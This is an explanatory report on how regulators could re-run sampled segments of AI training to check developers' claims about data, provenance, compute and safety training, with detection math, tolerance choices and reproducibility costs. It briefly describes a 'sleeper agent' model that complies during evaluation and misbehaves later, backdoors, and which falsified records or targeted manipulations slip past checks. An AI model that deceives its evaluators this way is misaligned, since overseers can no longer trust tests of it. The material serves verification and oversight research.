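# Re-running parts of AI training to check developers' claims under national regulation

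## What it means to re-run training, and which claims a regulator would check

In AI auditing, replay means running all or part of a recorded training run again and comparing the result with the record. A company that trains a large AI model usually makes claims about how it did so, such as what data it used, what the model started from and how much computing the training took. Outsiders mostly have to take these claims on trust. But if the company kept a detailed enough record, a public body could pick a stretch of the training, repeat the computation and check whether the results match. Here, "developer" means the party that trained the model and makes the claim, and "regulator" means the public body, or an auditor acting for it, that checks the claim.

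Regulators now hold many such claims. In the United States, several states have enacted or amended AI disclosure laws within a few months, and companies must now produce transparency reports and summaries of training data (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*). But existing privacy and consumer-protection agencies probably cannot investigate complaints about misleading data disclosures because they lack the expertise, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026).

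### How training works

A language model is a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic operations with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training is the search for good values of those numbers. It normally starts from random values and then repeats one short step, often tens of thousands of times or more. The computer takes a batch, a small portion of the training data, and runs the model on it. It computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions were from the real text. Then it computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved, and it shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the step as

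W_i = W_{i−1} − η · ∇L_{i−1}

where W_i stands for the weights after step i, L for the average loss over the batch, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the weights move.

Most large runs also use gradients from earlier steps to update the weights. The common optimizer AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to scale each update. These averages are the optimizer state. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer state at one point in training. Developers already save checkpoints so that they can resume after a hardware failure. Training also uses random numbers to set the starting weights and the order of the data. Computers generate these numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting value, called the seed, so anyone who knows the seed and the procedure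 can reproduce them.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at the company Gensyn so that others could audit it. The model is small, with 1.61 billion weights. Training took 80,957 steps on 48 graphics processors and 27.8 days of running time. Each step in the main phase used about 4.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the whole run used 400 billion. One seed, the number 42, fixes every random choice. The team published a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. A hash is a short string that a computer derives from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. A developer can therefore hand over a hash in advance as a commitment, which fixes the file without revealing it.

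After the main run on general data, the developer trains the model further in a stage called post-training. This stage may use, for example, sample conversations or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a score for each answer determines how the weights change. Much of what developers call safety training happens at this stage. The training steps are of the same kind as in the main run, but use different data and a different loss.

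### Why doing a step again is a check

A training step is a function that takes weights θ, optimizer state s and a batch d, and returns new weights θ′ and a new optimizer state s′. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write it as f(θ, s, d) = (θ′, s′). The result depends on nothing else from earlier in training, so a regulator can start from any checkpoint without redoing the steps before it.

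For example, a model might have a single weight w and predict y as w times x. The record lists w = 2.0 before the step, a learning rate of 0.1, no optimizer memory, and a batch of two examples: x = 1 with y = 3, and x = 2 with y = 5. If the loss is the squared error, the gradient for one example is 2(wx − y)x. The gradients are −2 for the first example and −4 for the second, which average to −3, so the new weight is 2.0 − 0.1 × (−3) = 2.3. If the record also lists 2.3 after the step, the step passes the check.

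Suppose the developer also trained on a third example, x = 1 with y = 0, and left it out of the record. Its gradient is +4, so the average over all three is about −0.67 and the real weight after the step is about 2.07. If the developer records 2.07, re-running the step on the declared batch will give 2.3 instead. If the developer records 2.3, the next step of the real run will not follow from it, because that step started from 2.07. A false record of one weight might still match by luck, but a false record of billions of weights has no realistic chance of doing so. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that even the part of a large model that sits on one chip, with every number rounded to a single bit, has far more than 2 to the power of a million possible values.

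The regulator needs the training transcript, which consists of the data in the order it was used, the code, the settings, the random seeds and the saved checkpoints. The natural unit to replay is a segment, the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, note that a government that re-ran every training run in full would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Practical schemes therefore replay only a sample of segments. Because different chips round numbers slightly differently, either the regulator must accept a small difference (the tolerance) between the replayed and recorded checkpoints, or the developer must train in a way that gives identical bits on any machine.

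### Four claims

The claims that a regulator might want to check in this way come in four kinds. A developer could put them like this:

- "We trained this model from scratch, starting from random weights and not from another company's model."
- "Before release we gave this model the safety training that our published framework describes."
- "We left the medical records in this database out of the training data."
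- "Training this model took fewer operations than the legal threshold, so the duties for the largest models do not apply to us."

The claim about starting weights concerns the model's origin, or provenance. The claim about the threshold is usually stated in FLOPs, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

All the claims except the one about safety training are that something did not happen: the developer did not build on an earlier model, use excluded data, or use more computing than it declared. These claims are harder to check because replay only compares the developer's record with itself. A match shows that the recorded inputs lead to the recorded weights, but not that the developer recorded everything. An unbroken record from a random start to the released weights narrows this gap considerably, since any extra training on that model would have to show up between two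 checkpoints. It would still not cover work outside the run, such as training another model that wrote part of the data.

### Why not just test the finished model?

Testing takes less compute than replay, and regulators and AI safety institutes already do it. But tests measure a model's behavior, while the four claims are about what the developer did. The weights don't record how many operations were used to train them. A model may have been trained on a document even if it fails to recite it. Two quite different training histories can also produce models that behave alike on every question an examiner asks.

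A further problem with safety training is that a developer can train a model to pass the test. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, recall an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic built a "sleeper agent", a model that complied during evaluation and misbehaved later. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue more generally that governance frameworks call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives, while behavioural tests measure only observable outputs. They are right about the tests, but replay fills only part of the gap. It can confirm which data and procedure produced a model, but someone still has to examine the model to find out whether it has a hidden objective.

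Even if a developer publishes everything, a reader who follows the recipe exactly will get slightly different weights because of rounding, and cannot tell from the difference whether the recipe was complete. Aguirre and Millet concluded in 2024 that retraining therefore cannot validate a developer's documentation, and they turned to security chips that certify the inputs and outputs of training while it runs. Supporters of replay try to deal with the rounding instead. Jia and colleagues measure the noise it causes and allow for it. Donaghy and colleagues remove the noise by forcing every sum into a fixed order on all machines, which makes training about five times slower than a well-optimized ordinary run.

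### How much of what developers publish can anyone check?

The evidence so far suggests that outsiders can verify few of the claims developers publish about their models. *From Claim to Check*, a 2026 audit by Chaudhury, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, of the kind published to vouch for a model's performance, safety and reliability. It used a six-field rubric to score whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released alongside it. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully specified the test protocol, or outsiders had no access to the context in which the evaluation took place.

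Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and 61 claims graded with a custom rubric cannot give a reliable rate for the whole industry. The results of a larger study are consistent with the audit's, though. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards (the short descriptions that accompany published models) on the hosting site Hugging Face and from 24 reports of HELM, a public benchmarking project. Mahule rated 38.1% of them well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

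Ambiguous wording and a half-specified protocol have little to do with training records. A developer could fix both by writing a better document, and Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard for that purpose. The third failure, missing access, is the one that matters for the four claims above. "We left this database out" can be a clear claim, but nobody can check it with only the finished model and the sentence. Someone has to see the transcript, or at least run a check on it in a place that both sides trust.

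### Where the idea came from

Jia and colleagues designed the first version of replay for machine learning to settle who owns a model, not to support regulation. Suppose a thief copies the finished weights and claims to have trained them. The real owner still has a record of the path that training took, which the thief lacks: the starting weights, the order of the batches and the intermediate checkpoints. The owner presents this record as a "proof-of-learning", and an arbiter re-executes some of the steps. The scheme's security depends on how much computing a thief would need to construct a path that leads to the stolen weights. By Jia and colleagues' analysis, working backwards through training takes at least as much computing as training does. Later papers found weaknesses in the scheme that could be attacked, and Choi and colleagues designed their own tests partly in response to those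 attacks.

Shavit adapted the method to enforce rules. In an ownership dispute, only the honest party has the true training record, but under regulation the potential cheat is the developer, who knows exactly what happened in training and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost to hide it. Shavit models the developer as a covert adversary, a party that breaks a rule only if it expects to go on appearing compliant. The regulator may therefore need only a good chance of detecting violations, backed by a penalty. Shavit lists properties that a training transcript could reveal, including total training compute, the content of the data and the share of steps that used reinforcement learning. The proposal also mentions safety training as something a rule could require and an inspector could look for. It covers both governments that oversee domestic companies and states that check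 on each other, and much of its machinery, such as on-chip logging and tracking of chip sales, is designed to withstand the resources of a state.

Later in 2023, Choi and colleagues formally defined the data part of the problem, which they call proof of training data. If a developer trained on dataset D* and obtained weights W*, a valid protocol must accept an honest report of D* with high probability. It must also reject, with high probability, any report of a different dataset D that a dishonest developer could feasibly produce. This requires faithfulness, meaning the regulator can detect checkpoints that did not come from training on the declared data, and uniqueness, meaning the developer cannot find another dataset that would have produced the same weights through honest training. Replay helps establish faithfulness, but it cannot establish uniqueness without rules for how training begins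 and the order in which the data is used.

By the paper's own account, its tests fall short of the definition. They are heuristics without a proof of security, and they miss small additions of data. The uniqueness defence also does not work for reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist until the model produces it. This last gap is a problem for a regulator because much safety training uses reinforcement learning.

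Since then, the engineering has advanced faster than the theory. In 2026 Liu and Sharma tested a scheme of signed step records with occasional replay on models of up to 2 billion weights, and it slowed a 2-billion-weight reference run by at most 19%. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports that all 1,800 steps replayed from fine-tuning runs on models of 7 and 8 billion weights matched the record bit for bit, and that a single run at 14 billion also matched throughout. These models are small compared with those that most concern regulators. The intended users also differ. Liu and Sharma write for researchers who doubt each other's results, *ReplayAudit* deals with fine-tuning that a customer has outsourced, and Donaghy and colleagues invite the public to verify their run step by step.

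## How a sampled replay works and how often it catches a false record

In a sampled replay, the developer first fixes its records and the regulator then checks a random part of them:

1. Before training starts, the developer hands over hashes of the data, the code, the settings and the random seed.
2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at the end of every segment.
3. After training, the developer commits to the checkpoints by handing over their hashes, and then gives the regulator the transcript.
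4. The regulator draws some of the segments at random.
5. For each of these segments, the regulator loads the opening checkpoint, re-executes the training steps on the recorded data and compares the result with the closing checkpoint.

Shavit proposed that developers make the commitment before training, when they do not yet know which weights the run will pass through and so cannot choose data to fit them. In this design, software on the chips logs the hash to prove that it existed before training. A national regulator could probably just accept a filing and record the date. The developer also commits without knowing which tests the regulator will run. Shavit suggests that regulators could keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

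The timing of the draw also affects the detection rate. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for scientists who check each other's training runs. The trainer commits to checkpoints after each pass over the data, and the draw uses random numbers from a source that does not exist until then. Drawing after each pass saves storage, because the trainer can delete every segment that the verifier did not draw. But if a fixed number of draws is spread over the passes, the trainer can tell when the checking has ended. The detection rates below therefore hold only if the draws stay hidden until the trainer has committed to the whole run.

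The segments also have to join up, or a developer could present good segments from one run and release the model from another. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for checking outsourced fine-tuning, prevents this by storing the checkpoints as one ordered list, so that each segment ends with the same file the next one starts from. The first file has to match the declared starting model, and the last has to match the delivered model. A regulator can check the joins for the entire run, because comparing hashes takes almost no compute.

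Saving checkpoints less often reduces storage, but the longer segments between them take longer to replay, and small falsehoods are harder to see in them. For a million-step fine-tuning run, Su and colleagues calculate that saving every 2,000 steps instead of every step cuts the stored evidence from 90.6 terabytes to 46.5 gigabytes. The fine-tuning scheme in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) stores only some checkpoints and recomputes the missing ones from their neighbours when a verifier needs them.

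### Comparing the replayed and recorded checkpoints

Take a segment that opens with recorded weights W_{i−1} and closes with recorded weights W_i. The regulator's replay ends at slightly different weights, Ŵ_i. Choi and colleagues measure the disagreement as

error = ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / ½(‖Ŵ_i − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖)

The double bars stand for distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all the weights. The top of the fraction is the gap between the replay and the record. The bottom is the distance the weights moved during the segment, averaged over the replay and the record, so a given gap counts for more in a segment where the weights hardly moved. The error is 0 if the two checkpoints are identical, and it can't exceed 2, which it reaches if the replay and the record moved in exactly opposite directions.

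A segment passes if the error stays below a tolerance ε. Hardware noise varies between replays, so the full definition requires the error to stay below ε with probability above 1 − δ, where δ is the small chance of failing an honest segment.

In the earlier one-weight example, the replay moved the weight from 2.0 to 2.3, but the developer had secretly used a third training example and recorded 2.07. Dividing the gap of 0.23 by the average movement of 0.185 gives an error of about 1.24. If an honest developer's hardware had rounded the result to 2.2999, the error would be about 0.0003. Almost any tolerance would separate these two cases.

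Real margins can be much narrower. Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance at ten times the largest error that the verifier finds when replaying segments of its own honest run. For a small image-recognition network whose operations do not repeat exactly on graphics processors, this gave tolerances between 0.05 and 0.84. The scale is slightly different here, and a segment that nobody computed scores 1. One false record passed because the verifier had drawn a segment in which the first 35 of 50 steps were real, so the error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65 in that case.

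If the tolerance is too tight, honest developers fail. In Su and colleagues' tests, up to 0.43% of honest steps fell outside the limits before they tripled the limits for actual use. If each honest segment failed at that rate, an honest developer would fail an audit of 60 segments about 23% of the time. A single mismatch is therefore a reason to look again, not proof of a violation. Choi and colleagues suggest retraining the segment several more times to see whether the recorded checkpoint is a clear outlier among the results.

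If a run repeats exactly, as that of Donaghy and colleagues does even on an ordinary PC, the tolerance can be zero.

### A seed that depends on the data

Replay alone cannot establish uniqueness, since some other dataset might honestly lead to the same final weights. Researchers have found two ways in which a developer might construct such an alternative history: choosing convenient starting weights, and composing or ordering the data so that the training steps move the weights in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues block both by taking away the developer's choice of seed. The seed s has to be

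s = H(H(d_1) ∘ H(d_2) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

Here d_1 to d_a are the training examples, H is a public hash function and ∘ joins strings end to end. The developer picks the last term, s_rand, a 32-bit number, so that it can train on the same data more than once with different seeds. Public random-number generators then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the data. The regulator can recompute s from the hashes of the examples, without seeing the examples, and check that the first checkpoint and the data order match.

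Changing one bit of one example changes its hash, which changes the seed, the starting weights and the entire data order. So if a developer later swaps in a different dataset, the new starting weights and data order won't match the recorded checkpoints. Composing the data in advance so that a batch pushes the weights in a particular direction doesn't work either, because the developer would have to know the weights when that batch comes up, and those depend on the data it is still composing.

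A developer could still try many values of s_rand to find one that leads to the weights it wants. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless for large networks. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's behavior, and a layer of b units has b! possible orderings (for 100 units, a number with 158 digits). Training from reordered starting weights produces final weights reordered in the same way. Random starts should therefore lead to an enormous number of different final weights, and the chance of landing near a particular set should be tiny. The argument fails for linear models, where every start leads to roughly the same final weights. It also depends on the different sets of final weights being far apart, which Choi and colleagues leave to future work to establish.

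The method also works for training in stages, provided that each new dataset gets a new seed and is large enough that nobody could search through its possible orders. It does not cover reinforcement learning, and it cannot reveal undeclared data that the developer mixes in, because that data never enters the hash.

### How many segments does the regulator have to replay?

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false, and replay exposes every false segment that the regulator draws. One random draw lands on a true segment with probability 1 − f. The chance that k draws all land on true segments is (1 − f)^k, so the chance of catching the developer is

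P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

To have probability P of catching a record in which a fraction f of the segments is false, the regulator needs to replay at least ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f) segments. If 5% of the record is false, 95% confidence requires ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so 59 segments. If 1% is false, it requires 299. For small f, the number needed for 95% confidence is about 3/f.

The formula allows the regulator to draw the same segment twice. This hardly matters when the sample is a small part of the run, but it does when false segments are so rare that the regulator needs a large sample. If one segment in a run of 10,000 is false and the regulator never draws a segment twice, its chance of including the false one in k draws is k/10,000. It therefore has to replay 9,500 segments for 95% confidence.

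| False segments in a run of 10,000 | Share of the record | Segments to replay for 95% confidence | Share of the run replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 59 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 299 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 2,600 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 | 95% |

When falsehoods are widespread, the number of segments the regulator needs to replay depends on the share that is false and hardly at all on the length of the run. The regulator can therefore replay a smaller share of a longer run. For example, 59 segments would be about 7% of the run by Donaghy and colleagues, but 0.7% of a run ten times as long with the same spacing.

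Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on small networks of at most about 500,000 weights. They fabricated 10%, 30% or 50% of a training record and let the verifier draw 10 segments to replay. The formula gives upper limits of 35%, 3% and 0.1% for the share of false records that should pass. The observed shares were 31–49%, 2–4% and zero, depending on the type of network. The 49% came from one type of network, for which 22 of 45 false records passed. This was mostly bad luck, since in 21 of those 22 cases none of the ten draws landed on a false segment. The fabrication was crude, because the weights did not change at all in the false segments, and the tests did not include records designed to survive replay. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if only one segment is altered, ten draws catch it with a probability of only 1.5–12% in runs of this size.

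Sampling therefore works best against falsehoods that affect much of the record. If a developer declares a large collection of documents but skips it in training, nearly every segment will be false, because the seed spreads those documents across the whole run. If a developer instead adds a few undeclared documents at one point in the run, only one segment will be false, and a sample is less likely to include it.

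Large penalties can partly make up for a low chance of detection, P, because a covert adversary weighs the gain from cheating against the risk. If a developer gains V when a falsehood goes unnoticed and loses L when the regulator finds it, the developer expects to lose by cheating when P × L is larger than (1 − P) × V. With ten draws and 5% of the record false, P is 40%, and a penalty of one and a half times the gain is enough. With one false segment in 10,000, even 59 draws give a P of only 0.59%, and the penalty would have to be about 170 times the gain. Su and colleagues use a fuller version of this calculation that includes the provider's saved computing costs and the risk of failing honest work. In their example, the provider must deposit about $490 if the verifiers replay 5% of the run, and about $2,440 if they replay 1%.

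### A cheaper test for every segment

Since nobody can afford to replay everything, Choi and colleagues looked for a test cheap enough to run on every segment. It relies on memorization. Just after training on a piece of text, a model predicts that text a little better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. For an example d and weights W, they define

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

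If the average loss on held-out text is 3.3 and the loss on d is 3.1, the memorization is 0.2. In an honest record, memorization of a segment's data should be highest at the checkpoint that ends the segment.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on a collection of web pages. The run had 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, or about 8.8 billion tokens, which was just under one pass over the data. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps gave 18 segments. The researchers also examined models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights from Pythia, a public family of models with a published data order. The peak appeared where expected. It was clearer in larger models and weaker towards the end of training, where the weights change less.

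Testing 1% of the data in each segment was enough. The regulator computes the loss on this sample at the segment's opening and closing checkpoints. It also computes the loss at the closing checkpoint on two other samples of the same size, one from the whole training set and one from held-out data. Each of these four calculations takes about a third as much compute as training on the same data, so the tests add 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the original training compute. Each segment the regulator replays adds a further 5.6% if there are 18 segments.

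The same measurements can confirm the data order. If the model has just trained on a segment's data, memorization should rise by more than the median amount for well over half of the segment's examples, compared with about half if the order is wrong. For example, the probability that at least 70 of 100 sampled examples would exceed the median by chance is about 1 in 25,000.

To check for omitted data, Choi and colleagues count how many of a segment's examples show as little rise in memorization as the lowest tenth of held-out examples. Very few should if the developer trained on the whole segment. If 3% of the segment's examples fall in this range, compared with 10% of held-out examples by definition, the developer can have skipped at most about 30% of the segment. Because this is only an upper limit, a high value is a reason to replay the segment but doesn't prove that data is missing.

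They then simulated several kinds of false record:

| False record | Memorization test | Size of the weight change | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs spliced together | Caught: memorization of earlier data stops at the join | Caught: a jump at the join | Proposed as confirmation |
| Splice with artificial checkpoints to smooth the join | Caught | No single jump to see | Not tested |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of declared data omitted | Caught | Not tested | Proposed as confirmation |
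| Undeclared data added to one segment (50% more of the same kind, or 5% of computer code) | Missed | Caught: a spike | Caught |

The memorization test misses added data because the regulator does not know which examples to test. Replay can detect added data without that knowledge. Choi and colleagues added about 3% more data to a segment of a training run for the 70-million-weight Pythia model, and replay detected the addition. The omission test's upper limit was too loose to be useful on that model, but the test worked on GPT-2 and the two larger Pythia models.

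In the full protocol, the regulator runs the tests that need little compute on every segment, replays the segments that look suspicious, and also replays a few at random. The random replays are necessary because a developer who added data to every segment would make all the weight changes larger, so none would stand out.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), because it misses small additions of data to a few segments. It also misses small direct changes to the weights. Misreported training settings might hide larger changes, and combinations of falsehoods might defeat tests that catch each one alone.

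### Later tests on larger models

These results date from 2023 and come from models that are small by today's standards, but later work supports the memorization effect at larger sizes. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and of OLMo, another open family, with 1 to 12 billion weights, for traces of the order of their original training data. In all but six, the model's predictions correlated with that order so strongly that the probability of a chance result was at most about 1 in 100 million. This is good evidence that larger models retain traces of their data order, even after further training. It is weaker evidence for the segment-by-segment test, because a correlation over a whole run can be clear even if the individual segments are too noisy to check.

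Su and colleagues ran a harder trial of the memorization test. They fine-tuned about 25 million of the roughly 4 billion weights in the language model Qwen3-4B, and simulated a provider who manipulates the training so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer to particular inputs. The manipulation succeeded in 86% of attempts with no check, and in the same share when the memorization test was the only check. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2023 protocol, which never relied on memorization alone, and the segments were only 10 steps long. But the result suggests that a regulator should use the memorization test to look for omitted data and spliced runs, not as a substitute for replay.

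Replay missed more manipulations when the segments were longer. Su and colleagues first compared checkpoints by the plain distance between their weights. None of the manipulations of Qwen3-4B passed with segments of one step, but 13% passed at 100 steps, 31% at 400 steps, and all of them at 2,000 steps. Noise builds up over a long segment even when the training is honest, so the tolerance has to grow, which leaves more room for a dishonest change. Choi and colleagues divide the distance by how far the weights moved. This experiment did not test that measure, but their segments of 1,000 steps are well within the range where the plain distance failed.

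Comparing gradients worked better. The verifier computes the gradient on the same batch at both the replayed and the recorded closing checkpoint, then measures the spread of the differences. The limit is the largest spread seen in honest replays on several types of graphics processor. In tests on two language models and an image model, none of the targeted manipulations stayed within the limit at any segment length up to 2,000 steps. Su and colleagues warn, however, that these measured limits may no longer hold after a substantial change to the model, the training method, the software or the hardware.

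## Making a run repeatable on the regulator's machines, and what it costs

The hardware noise that makes a tolerance necessary comes from rounding. Computers store decimal numbers with a fixed number of digits, so nearly every addition rounds its result, and the total can depend on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format, where the largest number is 65,504 and numbers near that size are 32 apart. Suppose a chip adds 65,504, −65,504 and 1. If it starts with the first two, they cancel and the total is 1. If it starts with the last two, the exact result is −65,503, which the format cannot hold, so the chip rounds it to −65,504 and the total is 0.

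Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and every number in the product of two matrices is a long sum of this kind. Different chips group the terms differently. Badash and colleagues found that the matrix unit in NVIDIA's Ampere chips adds 16 products in two groups of eight, while the unit in the later Hopper chips adds all 16 at once and keeps one more bit during the addition. In one short multiplication with a true answer of 0.002, an Ampere chip returned 0.0020 and another NVIDIA model, the L40S, returned 0.

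Donaghy and colleagues mention other causes. Some chips round once when they compute a × b + c while others round twice, and Apple's graphics chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero. The same random seed can also produce different numbers on different chips. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, drew random numbers from the same seed on five NVIDIA chip models, and the results agreed only for draws of up to 40,960 numbers. The transcript therefore has to specify the random-number generator as well as the seed.

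Using a different number of chips can change the results, even if the chips are identical, because the sums are split differently. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, changed the arrangement of chips during an ordinary training run in a 4-bit format. The loss differed from that of an undisturbed run at the next step, and the gap later reached 4.2%.

The noise is small in high-precision training. Srivastava and colleagues found that switching chips moved the final weights by a distance of about 1.1, compared with 133 for shuffling the training data. But developers are moving to formats with fewer bits because they are faster. When Rhyner and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-weight model in 4 bits on AMD and NVIDIA chips, the losses typically differed by about 1%, and by as much as 20% at some steps. A tolerance wide enough to accept that noise would also accept many differences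 with other causes.

### Three options for the regulator

A regulator can deal with the mismatch in three ways:

- accept a tolerance;
- replay on the same hardware that the developer used;
- require bitwise reproducibility, so that any machine gives the same bits.

Allowing the re-run to differ from the original within a set tolerance requires no extra computing from the developer. However, it weakens detection, especially over long segments, where Su and colleagues' manipulations stayed within the tolerance.

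Using the same hardware works because a chip makes the same rounding errors every time, as long as the software fixes the order of the additions. Ordinary training software often includes routines that add numbers in whatever order the parallel computations finish. Most frameworks have a deterministic mode that prevents this. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, distinguishes between fixing the seeds, which barely affects speed, and getting identical bits, which slows training somewhat. Rhyner and colleagues list a slowdown of 2% for Megatron Core, a software library for training large models. The slowdown seems to be larger elsewhere, since in their own tests their method ran up to 1.24 times as fast as ordinary 16-bit training but up to 1.70 times as fast as the deterministic version.

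Some developers already want deterministic training for their own purposes. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues), a project of the University of Michigan and ByteDance, compares training runs bit for bit to find software bugs and faulty hardware. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic. At least one leading developer has therefore already done voluntarily what a rule requiring deterministic training would mandate.

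Megatron Core's deterministic mode repeats a result only if the work is split across the chips in the same way, so the regulator would need as many chips as the developer used. It would also need the same model of chip, perhaps years later.

### Open-1B: the same bits on any machine

The best evidence on full bitwise reproducibility comes from Open-1B, Gensyn's auditable 1.61-billion-weight model. Its training run used six servers with eight NVIDIA H100 chips each and took 29.5 days, including interruptions. Anyone can replay any step on a consumer graphics card, an ordinary processor or a Mac.

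Donaghy and colleagues achieved this by fixing the order of every sum inside each chip, between the chips of a node and between nodes. They also defined the data as one sequence that does not depend on the number of chips. A single machine can then process all 48 chips' shares of the data one after another and add up the gradients in the same order as the cluster did. At the speed they measured on one node, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a step in the main phase, and about 25 hours for the 100 steps between two checkpoints.

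Most of the slowdown occurs inside the chips. The reproducible routines for matrix multiplication are slower because they can't use whatever order of operations is fastest for the chip, as NVIDIA's routines do. On six nodes, a reproducible step took about 22 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds in PyTorch, the standard training software, with its usual optimizations. Only 2.6 of the 22 seconds were spent adding up gradients across nodes. The published slowdown of 5.2 times excludes hashing the complete training state after every step, which took another 6 seconds and raised the slowdown to about 6.7 times. A regulator could avoid most of this extra time by asking for hashes only at checkpoints.

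Two details suggest that "five times slower" understates the slowdown. The reproducible version was 6.8 times slower on a single node, and the gap narrowed on six nodes because the slow network between them held back PyTorch more. A cluster with better connections would probably show a larger gap. Open-1B also did most of its matrix multiplications in 8-bit whole numbers, while the PyTorch comparison used 16-bit decimals. With 16 bits on both sides, the reproducible version was 8.8 times slower on six nodes. The 8-bit format also reduced quality somewhat, with a final training loss about 0.2 higher than in the 16-bit comparison, against a level of about 2.6.

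All nine authors work at Gensyn, which develops the reproducibility software, RepOps, and keeps it proprietary. Gensyn's web page *Verde* explains that the company runs a market in which anyone can sell computing power, so it needs a way to check the work of suppliers it doesn't trust. This commercial interest gives little reason to doubt the slowdown figures, which are unflattering to RepOps. It matters more for policy, because a legal duty that only one company's proprietary software could meet would be hard to defend.

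### Why other measurements give lower costs

An earlier version of RepOps seemed to slow training much less. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports a slowdown of 67% when training a Llama model with 1 billion weights on an A100 chip, but 374% on the older T4 chip and 312% for a smaller model on the A100. All the tests used one chip at a time and 32-bit numbers. The 32-bit format probably explains much of the difference from Open-1B, because ordinary 32-bit training makes little use of the fast matrix units, so there was less speed to lose.

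Arun and colleagues also describe what to do when two results disagree and both look honest. The two parties compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the first training step where they differ, then compare hashes of the operations within that step to find the first mismatch. A referee recomputes only that operation. A developer and a regulator could settle a failed replay the same way. This method requires that correct runs on different machines produce identical bits, since otherwise the hashes would differ from the first step onward.

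Rhyner and colleagues have found a method with less overhead that lets each chip add numbers in its usual order. The order doesn't matter if a sum involves no rounding. Numbers in a 4-bit format have so few digits that a chip can usually add their products exactly in its 32-bit running total. In tests on educational web text, this was possible for 99.2% of matrix multiplication results. The software uses quick upper bounds to check whether a result is certain to be exact, and recomputes it by a slower exact method if not. For attention and most of the gradient calculations, it uses the slower method from the start.

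With this method, 200 training steps of an 8-billion-weight model produced bit-for-bit identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips, and on one chip and four. For models of 8 to 14 billion weights, with the larger inputs tested, each step took 11.8–60.5% longer than in the same 4-bit training without exact sums, but was still at least as fast as in ordinary 16-bit training. If the result carries over to large clusters, bitwise reproducibility will add a fraction of the overhead it added for Gensyn. So far, the method has run on at most four chips at a time, and it only suits developers willing to train in 4 bits.

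### Leaving the developer's chips alone

Two other methods let the developer's chips add numbers in any order. In the first, Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the resulting differences by rounding. The developer and the auditor both compute in 64 bits and round to 32 after each layer of the network. Since their chips disagree only in the last few digits, both results usually round to the same number. Sometimes the results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the developer logs which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way. This gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. It made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times slower for the auditor.

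The obstacle is the size of the log, which took up about 18 megabytes for a step of 512 tokens, although the auditor needed only about 20 of its entries. The log grows with the number of tokens, so even if a larger model produced no more log data per token, a step the size of Open-1B's would produce about 170 gigabytes, and the entire run more than 13 petabytes (13 million gigabytes). The method also needs more precise arithmetic than the finished model uses, while the industry is moving towards less precision.

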